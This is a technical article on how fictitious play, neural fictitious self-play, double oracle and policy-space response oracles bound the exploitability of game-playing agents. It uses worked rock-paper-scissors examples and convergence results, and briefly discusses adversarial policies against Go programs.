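# Exploiter agents, population-based training and policy-space response oracles: how much of an opponent's strategy space they cover

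## Counter-strategies, best responses and what it means to cover them

Fictitious self-play, population-based training, league training with exploiter agents, and policy-space response oracles all train an agent for competitive games by having it play a collection of opponents, which may include old versions of itself and agents trained only to beat it. These methods are used because an agent that learns by playing its current self can become very strong on average and still lose repeatedly to a strategy that never came up in training. In Go, for example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to play against the superhuman program KataGo. It won more than 97% of those games, even though it lost to human amateurs. It takes a little game theory to state precisely the question of how far training against many opponents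 closes such gaps, especially those that people can find and use.

### Games, policies and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player wins whatever the other loses. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation it can face. In modern agents the rule is usually a neural network. A mixture chooses at random among several policies with set probabilities. Randomness matters most when players move at the same time or hide their cards, because an opponent can then punish a predictable choice.

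Against a fixed opponent, or a fixed mixture of opponents, the best response is the policy that earns the most on average. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Zero-sum games also have a value, which is the average payoff that the first player can secure whatever the second does, and that the second can stop the first from exceeding. An equilibrium policy guarantees this value, but the guarantee is purely defensive. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the value is 0 and the equilibrium is to throw each shape a third of the time. Against someone who always throws rock, the equilibrium player breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the habit would throw paper and win every round.

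Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. In the definition that Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, give for a single policy π,

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ)

Here v is the value of the game to the player using π, and u(π, σ) is that player's average payoff when the opponent uses σ. The minimum is over every legal opponent policy, and the σ that attains it is the best response to π. If the result is zero, no counter-strategy exists.

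Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper beats it every time and 0 − (−1) = 1. Suppose instead that a player throws rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays rock beats the scissors and loses to the paper, for an average of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per round. Always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.3. A mixed reply cannot do better, because it earns a weighted average of those three numbers. Testing this player only against rock and scissors would miss the weakness, since the player beats both on average.

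Published exploitability figures are not always directly comparable, because papers scale them differently. For a pair of policies, NashConv is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that this sum is often also called exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the sum by the number of players. For uniformly random play in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, the same paper reports a NashConv of 4.74. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), which presents a library of card games for research, reports an exploitability of 2.37, which is the same result divided by the number of players, two.

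To find the minimum in the formula exactly, a computer has to work through the whole game. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It queries the trained network at every decision point, records the resulting policy, and then computes each player's best response by dynamic programming, working back from the ends of the game tree to its root. The amount of computation rises quickly with the size of the game. Davis, Burch and Bowling put a best-response computation for limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^18 game states, at 76 processor-days, and call the same computation hopeless for a no-limit version with about 10^76. For games that large, researchers turn to reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial, error and reward. They freeze one player's policy, which makes that player part of the environment and leaves a one-player problem. Reinforcement learning can then search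 for a good reply, though it may not find the best one.

### Self-play and cycles

Self-play means training an agent against its current self or recent copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple form in which the learner looks for a policy that beats its current one, replaces the current policy with it, and repeats. This helps because the opponent improves along with the learner. An agent trained against a much weaker fixed opponent soon wins every game and has nothing more to learn from it.

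This works if the game is transitive, meaning that each policy v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w depends only on the difference, f(v) − f(w). A policy that beats the latest version then beats all the earlier ones too. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. It has no such ratings, since paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. If self-play starts from an agent that always throws rock, the best responses are paper, then scissors, then rock again, and after 300 steps the agent has returned to rock for the hundredth time. Every version wins every round against its predecessor, yet exploitability stays at 1 throughout. In an account of its StarCraft II work, DeepMind (2019) described such an agent as "chasing its tail" and attributed this to forgetting, in which the newest version can no longer counter what an older one did.

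Most games fall somewhere between a strict ranking of players and a pure cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. They also warn that an agent that looks useless inside a pool may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet, and that the pool's own results will not reveal this. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is simply the worse choice, because they have not seen it beat scissors. This warning matters for every method that stores a pool of opponents.

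Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong with self-play, but it does not predict what will happen in every game, and how much damage cycling does in practice is less settled. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared learning algorithms by exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information, over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods built on fictitious play, and on double oracle, the ancestor of policy-space response oracles, did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods, which gradually raise the probability of actions that have led to higher rewards. This is probably because practical learners move in small steps rather than switching from pure rock to pure paper, and usually receive a bonus for keeping their play random, which pulls them toward the middle of the cycle.

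### Three things that coverage can mean

Coverage is the share of effective counter-strategies that the agent has both met in training and learned to answer. Both conditions matter because an agent may meet an attack many times and still not learn the reply. There are at least three ways to define the set of counter-strategies being counted, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

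The widest set contains every legal strategy. Exploitability and population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of a stored population can reach, are both measured against this set. No training run can visit the whole set, because even Leduc hold'em has more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. A policy can still be safe against strategies it has never faced, as the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors is. The number of opponents in a population is also a poor measure of coverage. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding a second copy of scissors changes nothing, because it produces no new pattern of results.

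A narrower set contains the strategies that some learning algorithm finds within a budget. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use this idea to define the "training-compute robustness" of a Go policy as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the policy at a stated rate and uses no more computation per move than the policy does. The figure depends on the training methods allowed and on the attacker's access, such as whether it may query the victim's network while planning its moves. Experiments can only put an upper bound on the figure, because nobody can try every training method. They can therefore prove that robustness is low, by training a successful adversary with little computation, but not that it is high.

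Human-reachable strategies are those that people can discover, or learn from examples, and then carry out. Discovery and execution are different abilities. For example, a machine found the Go attack of Wang and colleagues, but human experts then learned to play it without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues use the term "human robustness" for a different property, which is whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over the program's moves at well-chosen moments, would have avoided the disaster. A program could fail that test because of an attack too intricate for any person to perform. It could also pass while losing to a human plan, if that plan would have beaten ordinary human defenders too.

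Zero exploitability means that no opponent, human or machine, can gain on average. A small exploitability is nearly as good, because it caps that gain. Robustness to learned attackers alone, or to people alone, gives no such guarantee against the other group or against opponents in general. A learned attacker can play millions of games against a frozen copy of its victim, where a person may get a few dozen, so people will be unable to find many learned attacks. A person can reason toward a long plan whose early moves all look bad, or borrow an idea from another game, and a learning algorithm that improves by small steps may never find the same strategy. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found the easily discovered exploits and made the victim immune to them, which is reasonable if "easily" means easily for a self-play learner. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play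 discourages exploration because the learner faces a single opponent with the same strength and habits as its own.

Considering every possible opponent strategy can also put the emphasis in the wrong place. Davis and colleagues observe that exploitability measures the worst case but not how easily an opponent will find it. Suppose two policies can both lose the maximum, one whenever the opponent makes a certain first move and the other only against one particular strategy. They have the same exploitability, but the second is safer. Similarly, Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player with one hidden losing line scores no better on this measure than a player who always resigns. Davis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Waugh in which a pool of Leduc hold'em strategies played one another. The correlation between exploitability and final ranking was only 0.15 or 0.30,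 depending on how Waugh ranked them. This shows that the worst case and the usual case can be far apart, although the opponents were all programs and the experiment did not test how people would have fared.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can cover every legal strategy if its assumptions hold, and these tend to include accurate best responses and enough rounds of training. Exact measurement also covers every legal strategy, but only for one particular trained agent and only in games that a computer can traverse in full. Such games are no longer tiny, and those in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are more than 10,000 times larger than Leduc hold'em. In games too large for this, researchers usually rely on head-to-head play. An ablation removes one component and repeats the test, which helps identify a cause. For instance,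 in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues hid the attacker's position from a simulated robot, and the robot stopped losing to the attacker. An ablation of a training method, though, measures a component's worth only against the opponents in the test. Human play is the only direct evidence about which strategies humans can reach. One repeatable human win proves that a human can reach a winning strategy, whereas a string of human defeats shows only that those players didn't find one in the time they had, and the result may depend on whether they were looking for flaws or simply playing well.

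Much of the evidence about large games will come from trained adversaries, which give only a lower bound on exploitability. The formula for exploitability takes the minimum over all opponents, so any single opponent yields a figure no higher than the true one. An attacker that tried only rock and scissors against the 50-30-20 player would find no weakness, even though the player's true exploitability is 0.3.

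Real attack methods miss weaknesses in just this way. Timbers and colleagues tested two methods in a large two-player poker game, against opponents simple enough that the exact answer was known. Against a player who always calls, the true NashConv is 2.33 big blinds per game (the big blind is a forced bet, used here as the unit of stakes). Their learned attacker found 1.61 of this, or 69%, while an older method, a shallow search with a hand-written poker rule, found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% and the older method 65%. Each method missed about a third of the available gain against an opponent that the other exploited almost fully, even though both opponents were very simple.

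A failed attack is therefore evidence only about the strategies that this algorithm can find with this budget. Bighashdel and colleagues use an existing term, "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, for a pair of policies that has survived such a search. A different algorithm or starting point may give a different result. When Tseng and colleagues attacked one of their hardened Go programs, one adversary stalled at a 4% win rate, while another won 59% of its games against the same program with the same amount of search.

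## What is proved about fictitious play and fictitious self-play

Self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors because each new version responds only to the version before it. In fictitious play, the oldest method considered here, the learner plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. George W. Brown described it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper as a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game.

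### Brown's procedure

Two players play the same game over and over. Their first moves are arbitrary. In every later round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats these frequencies as a mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. If x(t) is the first player's average after t rounds and i(t+1) is the action that player chooses next, then

x(t+1) = t/(t+1) · x(t) + 1/(t+1) · i(t+1)

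where i(t+1) is a best response to the opponent's average, y(t), and y follows the same rule. The newest action enters with weight 1/(t+1), so every round counts equally, however long ago it was. Berger (2007), in *Brown’s Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, while nearly all later work has them update at the same time.

The table shows ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Both players open with rock and break ties between equally good replies in the order rock, paper, scissors. They therefore always make the same choice, so one record covers both players.

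| Round | Shape played | Rocks, papers, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Best response to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | paper |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | paper |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 | paper (tied with scissors) |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 | scissors |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 0.40 | scissors |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 0.33 | scissors |
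| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0.29 | scissors |
| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 0.25 | scissors |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 | rock (tied with scissors) |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | 0.20 | rock |

After round 4, for example, the record is one rock and three papers. Scissors would have lost once and won three times, a net gain of 2 points over four rounds, so the exploitability is 0.5. It was lower after round 3, and in general it does not fall steadily.

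Successive runs of a single shape have lengths 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Wang (2025) gives the exact pattern in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. After 900 rounds, each player has therefore thrown 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, and the average strategy has an exploitability of about 0.022. After 90,000 rounds the exploitability is 0.0022, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. The players' round-by-round play never improves. After round 900 each of them throws rock 61 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could win every one of those rounds.

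### Convergence and its speed

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria. This holds for any starting moves, any rule for choosing between equally good replies, and both simultaneous and alternating updates. The exploitability of the averages therefore tends to zero, even when the opponent can use any legal strategy, including those neither player ever used. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games with many equilibria the average keeps moving among them and never settles on one. The guarantee still holds in these games, because every equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is unexploitable.

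The theorem does not give the number of rounds needed for the average to be good enough, but Robinson's argument implies that after t rounds the duality gap, or NashConv, shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant, where m and n are the numbers of actions available to the two players. With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so on this bound alone a tenfold reduction could take 10^18 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in all games, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

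The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied a game in which each player names one of n numbers and the first player wins a point if they match. They constructed a sequence of play whose gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n), by nesting long stretches of play from the same game with fewer numbers. The construction requires every tie to be broken in the most damaging way, and Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono later showed that a fixed tie-breaking order restores the rate of t^(−1/2) in this game. That left a weaker form of the conjecture open until Wang found a ten-action game with a rate of t^(−1/3) and no ties after the first move. Wang's game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy undoes progress in the others.

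*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) extended this to every rate of the form t^(−1/k). The proof was developed with the help of AI models and checked in Lean. The game for a given k has (k+1)² − 5 actions per player. With 20 actions the rate is t^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction eventually takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With 76 actions it takes 100 million times as many. So no single power of t gives a convergence rate that holds for all zero-sum games.

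These games are purpose-built, and fictitious play may converge much faster in ordinary ones. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs were consistent with Karlin's rate. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a proof by Harris that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at rate 1/T, so the discrete steps cause the slowness. But Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game ensure the faster rate, and the theorem doesn't show how exploitable an agent still is when its training stops.

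Outside two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play may not converge even in the limit. Lloyd Shapley gave a non-zero-sum example with two players and three actions each, in which the averages never converge. The players cycle as they do in rock-paper-scissors, but each run of the same actions is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor. Each new run therefore makes up a substantial share of the whole history and keeps shifting the averages. In rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so its share of the history shrinks.

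### Approximate responses and sequential games

Brown's players compute exact best responses, which no learning algorithm can promise. Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved that approximate ones are enough under certain conditions. Their process has the form

σ(n+1) = (1 − α) · σ(n) + α · (b + M)

Here σ(n) is the current pair of average strategies, α is a step size that may change from round to round, and M is an error in the update. The response b only has to earn within ε of the best possible. The averages still approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if

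1. ε shrinks to zero, at any speed;
2. the step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite;
3. the errors M cancel out or fade over time.

The proof compares the process with a smooth path along which the average always moves straight toward a best response. Such a path converges to equilibrium in these games, and errors that shrink to zero do not prevent the process from converging too. Brown's step size of 1/n meets the proof's conditions, and so does 1/√n, which gives more weight to recent play.

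Poker raises a further difficulty because a complete strategy specifies an action for every combination of cards and bets, and the number of such strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) avoids listing them by averaging the policies separately in each situation. Each policy must be weighted by how often its own actions lead to that situation. Suppose a player has used two policies equally often. One raises only 10% of the time but always bluffs afterwards, while the other always raises and never bluffs. A plain average of the two bluffing rates is 50%, but only one raise in eleven comes from the first policy, so the correct rate after a raise is about 9%. In Leduc hold'em, the weighted method reliably came much closer to equilibrium over 400,000 iterations than an earlier version without the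 weights.

This exact method visits every state of the game in every iteration. Fictitious self-play, introduced in the same paper, learns from sampled games instead. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to the opponents' average policy, and supervised learning, which fits a model to recorded examples, estimates the agent's own average policy. The opponents' average changes only a little between iterations, so the learner can build on its previous response. If that response earns ε less than the best response, then after the average moves by a step of size α, it earns at most ε + α(R − ε) less than the best response to the new average, where R is the range of payoffs in the game. At iteration 1,000, with α = 1/1,000, the change adds at most a thousandth of that range to the shortfall. Heinrich and colleagues therefore hoped that a fixed amount of learning per iteration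 would be enough, but they left a proof as an open question.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Neural networks made the sampled method practical for larger games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), Heinrich and Silver gave each agent two networks and two memories. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Before each game, the agent chooses which network will play. With probability η it uses the response network, and otherwise the averaging network. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1.
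2. The agent plays, and stores each move with its reward and the situation that followed in a first memory, which keeps only recent play.
3. If the response network was playing, the agent also copies the situations and its chosen actions into a second memory.
4. The response network trains on the first memory to predict the total reward that each action leads to. Since the other agents mostly play their averages, picking the action with the highest prediction approximates a best response to those averages.
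5. The averaging network trains on the second memory to imitate the agent's own past responses. This network is the approximate equilibrium policy that the method delivers.

The parameter η must be above zero because agents that only played their averages would produce no examples of their responses for the averaging network to imitate. If they only played their responses (η = 1), the method would reduce to ordinary deep Q-learning. Heinrich and Silver found that in Leduc hold'em, neither the latest policy nor the average of past policies approached equilibrium under that setting, although the full method did. They attributed the failure to experience that was too narrow and too repetitive. Progress stalled at η = 0.5.

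The second memory also has to represent the whole of training. Once it is full, the agent replaces entries by reservoir sampling, which randomly selects what to keep so that every past move has the same chance of remaining. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves instead, training diverged. In limit Texas hold'em, however, they used a variant that favours newer moves. This corresponds roughly to a constant step size and so violates the second condition of Leslie and Collins. When Heinrich and Silver tested constant step sizes with exact computation, progress levelled off before reaching equilibrium. The support for the large-scale version therefore comes more from its results in play than from the theorem.

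### How far the guarantee reaches

The convergence theorems for fictitious play apply to the average policy, so they guarantee nothing about an agent that plays its latest response. To use the average, a developer must either store every past policy and draw one at random before each game, or train a second network to imitate the mixture. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) calls policy averaging "impractical and costly" and favours newer methods that penalise the learner for straying from a periodically updated reference policy. Under suitable conditions, the latest policy then converges without averaging. The paper's own version outperformed neural fictitious self-play in sequential games with continuous actions.

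An imitation network also introduces errors. Heinrich and colleagues show that a mistake in estimating the average at iteration n acts like an error M about n times as large, because M is multiplied by a very small step size. A network that repeatedly misjudges the same rare situation in the same direction can therefore violate the third condition, even if the mistake looks small.

The requirement that responses approach the best response is harder to satisfy. Random mistakes do limited damage. When Heinrich and Silver added random noise to an exact best-response calculation, learning slowed but continued at every noise level they tried. But a learner stuck in a local optimum, where only a large change to its policy would help, makes the same mistake every time. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players whose learning method never discovers scissors might open with rock, switch to paper,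 and play paper forever. After 100 rounds their average strategy is 99% paper and neither can find an improvement, so training appears to have converged. But that average is close to an equilibrium only of the smaller game without scissors. In the full game, scissors would win 0.98 points per round against it on average.

The same reasoning applies to any fixed set of strategies within which the learner reliably finds the best response. Fictitious play then converges to a policy that is safe against that set, but not necessarily against strategies outside it. For real learners the set has no sharp boundary, because what they can find depends on which opponents they face, but the guarantee still covers only strategies they can find. More rounds of the same training need not help against a human plan that the learner can't find.

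Even when training discovers a counter-strategy, a uniform average can give it too little weight. Suppose an attack wins 1 point per game against an agent that doesn't guard against it and nothing against one that does, while guarding loses 0.02 points per game against opponents who don't use the attack. If the attack appears in 10 of 1,000 past rounds, guarding would save 10 points over the 1,000 rounds and lose 19.8. The best response to the average is therefore not to guard, and an opponent who always uses the attack will win a point in every game.

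Exact fictitious play eventually corrects this, because the attack remains the opponent's best response and its share of the record grows. But the correction takes longer the later it starts. If the attack first appears after a million rounds, the opponent has to use it 20,000 times before guarding becomes worthwhile. The agent's average strategy also changes slowly. After a million further rounds of guarding, it still leaves the attack open about half the time. A learned opponent may drift away from the attack before then, or the training run may end.

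Giving recent play more weight makes the learner react faster. With step sizes of 1/√n, which Leslie and Collins allow, about 20 uses of the new attack would be enough after a million rounds. But the learner also forgets faster, and a strategy that last appeared 5,000 rounds earlier would have lost more than 99% of its weight. Another remedy is to choose opponents according to how often they beat the learner, as the StarCraft II league does. Policy-space response oracles, a framework in which Bighashdel and colleagues include fictitious play as a special case, can instead compute the weights from the results between stored policies. A single copy of a strong attack can then receive a large weight as soon as it joins the pool.

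## What is proved about policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) grew out of the double oracle algorithm. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced that algorithm for a robot that must cross a building while avoiding hidden sensors. The robot picks a route and an opponent places the sensors, and neither knows the other's choice. This is a zero-sum game with far too many routes to list.

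### The double oracle algorithm

Each player begins with a small stored set of strategies, often a single one. The algorithm then repeats three steps.

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only their stored strategies. This gives an equilibrium mixture for each player.
2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's mixture among all the strategies in the full game. The procedure that does this is the "oracle". For the robot it can be an ordinary shortest-path algorithm.
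3. Add the responses to the stored sets, and stop if neither of them is new.

The best responses also bound the value of the game. The value is at most what the first player's best response earns against the second player's mixture, and at least what the first player's mixture earns against the second player's best response. The difference between these bounds is the NashConv of the two mixtures, so a user who stops early knows how large the remaining error is.

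Computing the weights makes a large difference when a strong attack is rare. In the earlier example, the attack wins 1 point against an unguarded agent, and guarding loses 0.02 points against opponents who don't attack. The agent starts with an unguarded policy and the opponent with an ordinary one. The opponent's best response is the attack, and once it is in the stored set, the opponent attacks every time in the restricted equilibrium. The agent's best response is then to guard. In the next restricted game, the agent guards 98% of the time and the opponent attacks 2% of the time, which is the equilibrium. In fictitious play, by contrast, the attack would first have to outweigh a long record of earlier rounds.

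In a finite game, the algorithm provably ends at an equilibrium. If both best responses are already in the stored sets, they gain nothing against the restricted equilibrium, because no stored strategy does. No other strategy earns more than a best response, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. If at least one response is new, a stored set grows, which can happen only finitely many times. *CAP-DO* (2026), which uses a learned model to choose the starting sets, restates that the proof requires exact solutions to the restricted games, exact best responses over the full game, and no limit on the number of rounds. Under these conditions, the algorithm adds at most as many strategies as were missing from the starting sets.

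Like Robinson's theorem for fictitious play, this guarantee covers every legal strategy, but the algorithm reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds, whereas fictitious play converges only in the limit. McMahan and colleagues also found the algorithm fast in practice. It needed between 14 and 47 rounds on seven versions of the robot problem. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18 seconds, compared with 8,713 seconds for solving the whole game directly, although a memory shortage caused part of that difference.

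### From double oracle to PSRO

A shortest-path algorithm can serve as an exact oracle for route planning, but no exact oracle exists for a game like StarCraft. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaced the exact response with one that a neural network learns. The resulting method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts from one or more stored policies for each player, such as a policy that acts at random, and repeats these steps.

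1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Compute a meta-strategy for each player from the table. This is a set of probabilities over that player's stored policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. At the start of every training game, draw a frozen opponent from the other player's meta-strategy.
4. Add the new policies to the stored sets, play the games needed to fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 2.

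The rule used in step 2 is called the meta-strategy solver. Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are the same loop with different solvers. The table shows what each solver does in rock-paper-scissors when the loop starts from rock.

| Where the meta-strategy puts its weight | Resulting method | Rock-paper-scissors from rock, with exact responses |
|---|---|---|
| All on the newest stored policy | The simple form of self-play, also called iterated best response | Adds paper, scissors, rock and so on forever |
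| All on the policy still in training | Self-play against the current self | Depends on how the learner takes its steps |
| Equally on all stored policies, counting repeats | Fictitious play | Exploitability of 0.20 after ten rounds, then a slow decline |
| On the equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle | Adds paper, then scissors, and stops at the exact equilibrium |

The equilibrium of the table is the usual choice, but it often gives most stored policies no weight. Lanctot and colleagues worried that a response trained against so few opponents would play badly in situations those opponents never bring about. Their solver, projected replicator dynamics, raises the probability of policies that earn more than average and lowers the rest, but keeps every policy at or above a set minimum. Bighashdel and colleagues describe this as protection against overfitting, and list later solvers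 that do the same by stopping the equilibrium computation early or by mixing in equal weights or earlier meta-strategies.

### Population exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors also shows how a stored set can be better than the equilibrium computed from it. If the set starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium restricted to those two strategies always plays paper, and scissors beats that in every round. The exploitability is still 1, although the player now has a second option.

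The player can do better with a different mixture of the same two shapes. If the player throws rock with probability r and paper otherwise, an opponent who plays paper earns r on average, and one who plays scissors earns (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r. The opponent's best average payoff is lowest when these two are equal, at r = 1/3, where it is 1/3.

| Stored set | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Population exploitability |
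|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | 1/3 each | 0 |

Population exploitability is the number in the last column. For a stored set Π,

PE(Π) = min over σ of exploitability(σ)

where σ ranges over all the mixtures of policies in Π. The opponent may still use any strategy in the full game. Population exploitability therefore measures what a set of policies could achieve with ideal weights, and it reaches zero when the set contains everything that some equilibrium needs. It can never rise when a new policy joins, because the old mixtures all remain available.

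The exploitability of the restricted equilibrium can rise as double oracle adds strategies. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2 points, and A draws with C. If double oracle starts from A, the exploitability is 1. It then adds B, which becomes the restricted equilibrium, and the exploitability rises to 2. A mixture of two thirds A and one third B would have lowered it to 2/3. In the paper's nine-strategy extension of this example, exploitability rose in every round except the last. Stopping such a run early may therefore produce an agent that is more exploitable than the initial one.

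### How long the guarantee can take

Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle has to add every strategy in rock-paper-scissors, since the only equilibrium uses all three. It may also have to add every strategy in a game whose only equilibrium uses just one. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove this in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* with a game in which both players name a whole number below some limit. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. In the only equilibrium, both players name the largest number allowed.

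If double oracle starts from 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. The restricted equilibrium is then to name 1, to which the best response is 2, and so on up to the limit. Every mixture of the numbers found so far loses at least 1 point per game to the largest number allowed, so population exploitability stays at 1 or more until the final round. Zhang and Sandholm let the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, which keeps the description of the game short. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 numbers, and double oracle starting from 0 needs 1,048,575 rounds to reach the largest, which a person who read the rules would name at once.

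The result depends on the bonus for winning by exactly one. Without that bonus, every larger number is an equally good response, and the algorithm is this slow only if it always picks the smallest. If it picked at random among the equally good responses, it would need about 14 rounds on average for 20 digits.

An exact equilibrium may also be unnecessary. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player chooses a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. Every equilibrium uses every possible string, so the exact solution takes exponentially many rounds. But after 2t rounds, neither player can gain more than 1/t by changing strategy. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds usually give strong play in games of practical interest, even those far too large to list.

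### Solvers that use only stored results

When PSRO has stored only rock and paper, the only useful information in its payoff table is that paper beats rock. The reason to keep some rock is that it beats scissors, which isn't in the table. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that every fixed rule for computing a meta-strategy from stored payoffs has this weakness. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. This is true even if all the best responses are exact.

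The proof constructs the game while the algorithm is running. The rule's output depends only on payoffs that are already in the table, so an adversary who is designing the game can work out the next mixture and then invent a strategy with three properties:

- it is a best response to that mixture;
- it was not a best response to any earlier mixture;
- it beats every strategy invented so far.

The algorithm therefore finds the strategies one at a time, and the last one beats all the others and forms an equilibrium by itself. The rule may instead pick a mixture that a stored strategy already exploits heavily. The best response is then a strategy already stored, so the algorithm can stall permanently. A rule that gave equal weight to each distinct strategy found so far would stall in rock-paper-scissors, because the best response to half rock and half paper is paper. Fictitious play avoids this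 because it counts repeats, so the weight on paper keeps growing until scissors becomes the best response.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that these games need not be hard for a solver with better information. Let S be the number of strategies the equilibrium uses, which the construction requires to be odd. For any rule, the adversary can build the bad game so that a different series of mixtures leads to an equilibrium in at most S + 2 additions. If the game has 100 strategies and the equilibrium uses one, this takes 3 additions instead of 99. The first two additions complete a core of three strategies, and the equilibrium strategy is the only best response to one particular mixture of these three.

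However, the solver needs payoffs from the full game to pick that mixture, and nobody has them when the game is large. The theorems also describe worst cases, like the slow games for fictitious play, without showing how often such games come up. Any rule that happened to produce the right mixtures for one game would fail in another. Better information would not help in the bigger-number game, because the best response to any mixture of stored numbers is at most one more than the largest of them, so no choice of meta-strategy would speed up the search.

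### Choosing with information from the full game

Anytime PSRO, proposed by McAleer and colleagues, changes which mixture the new policy trains against. The exact version sets up a separate restricted game for each player, in which that player may use only stored policies while the opponent may use any strategy. Solving this game gives the least exploitable mixture of that player's stored policies, and the opponent's best response to that mixture is added to the opponent's set. In the example with A, B and C, exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3, whereas under double oracle it rises to 2. McAleer and colleagues prove that exploitability never increases from one round to the next, and that the method ends at an equilibrium after at most as many rounds as there are strategies.

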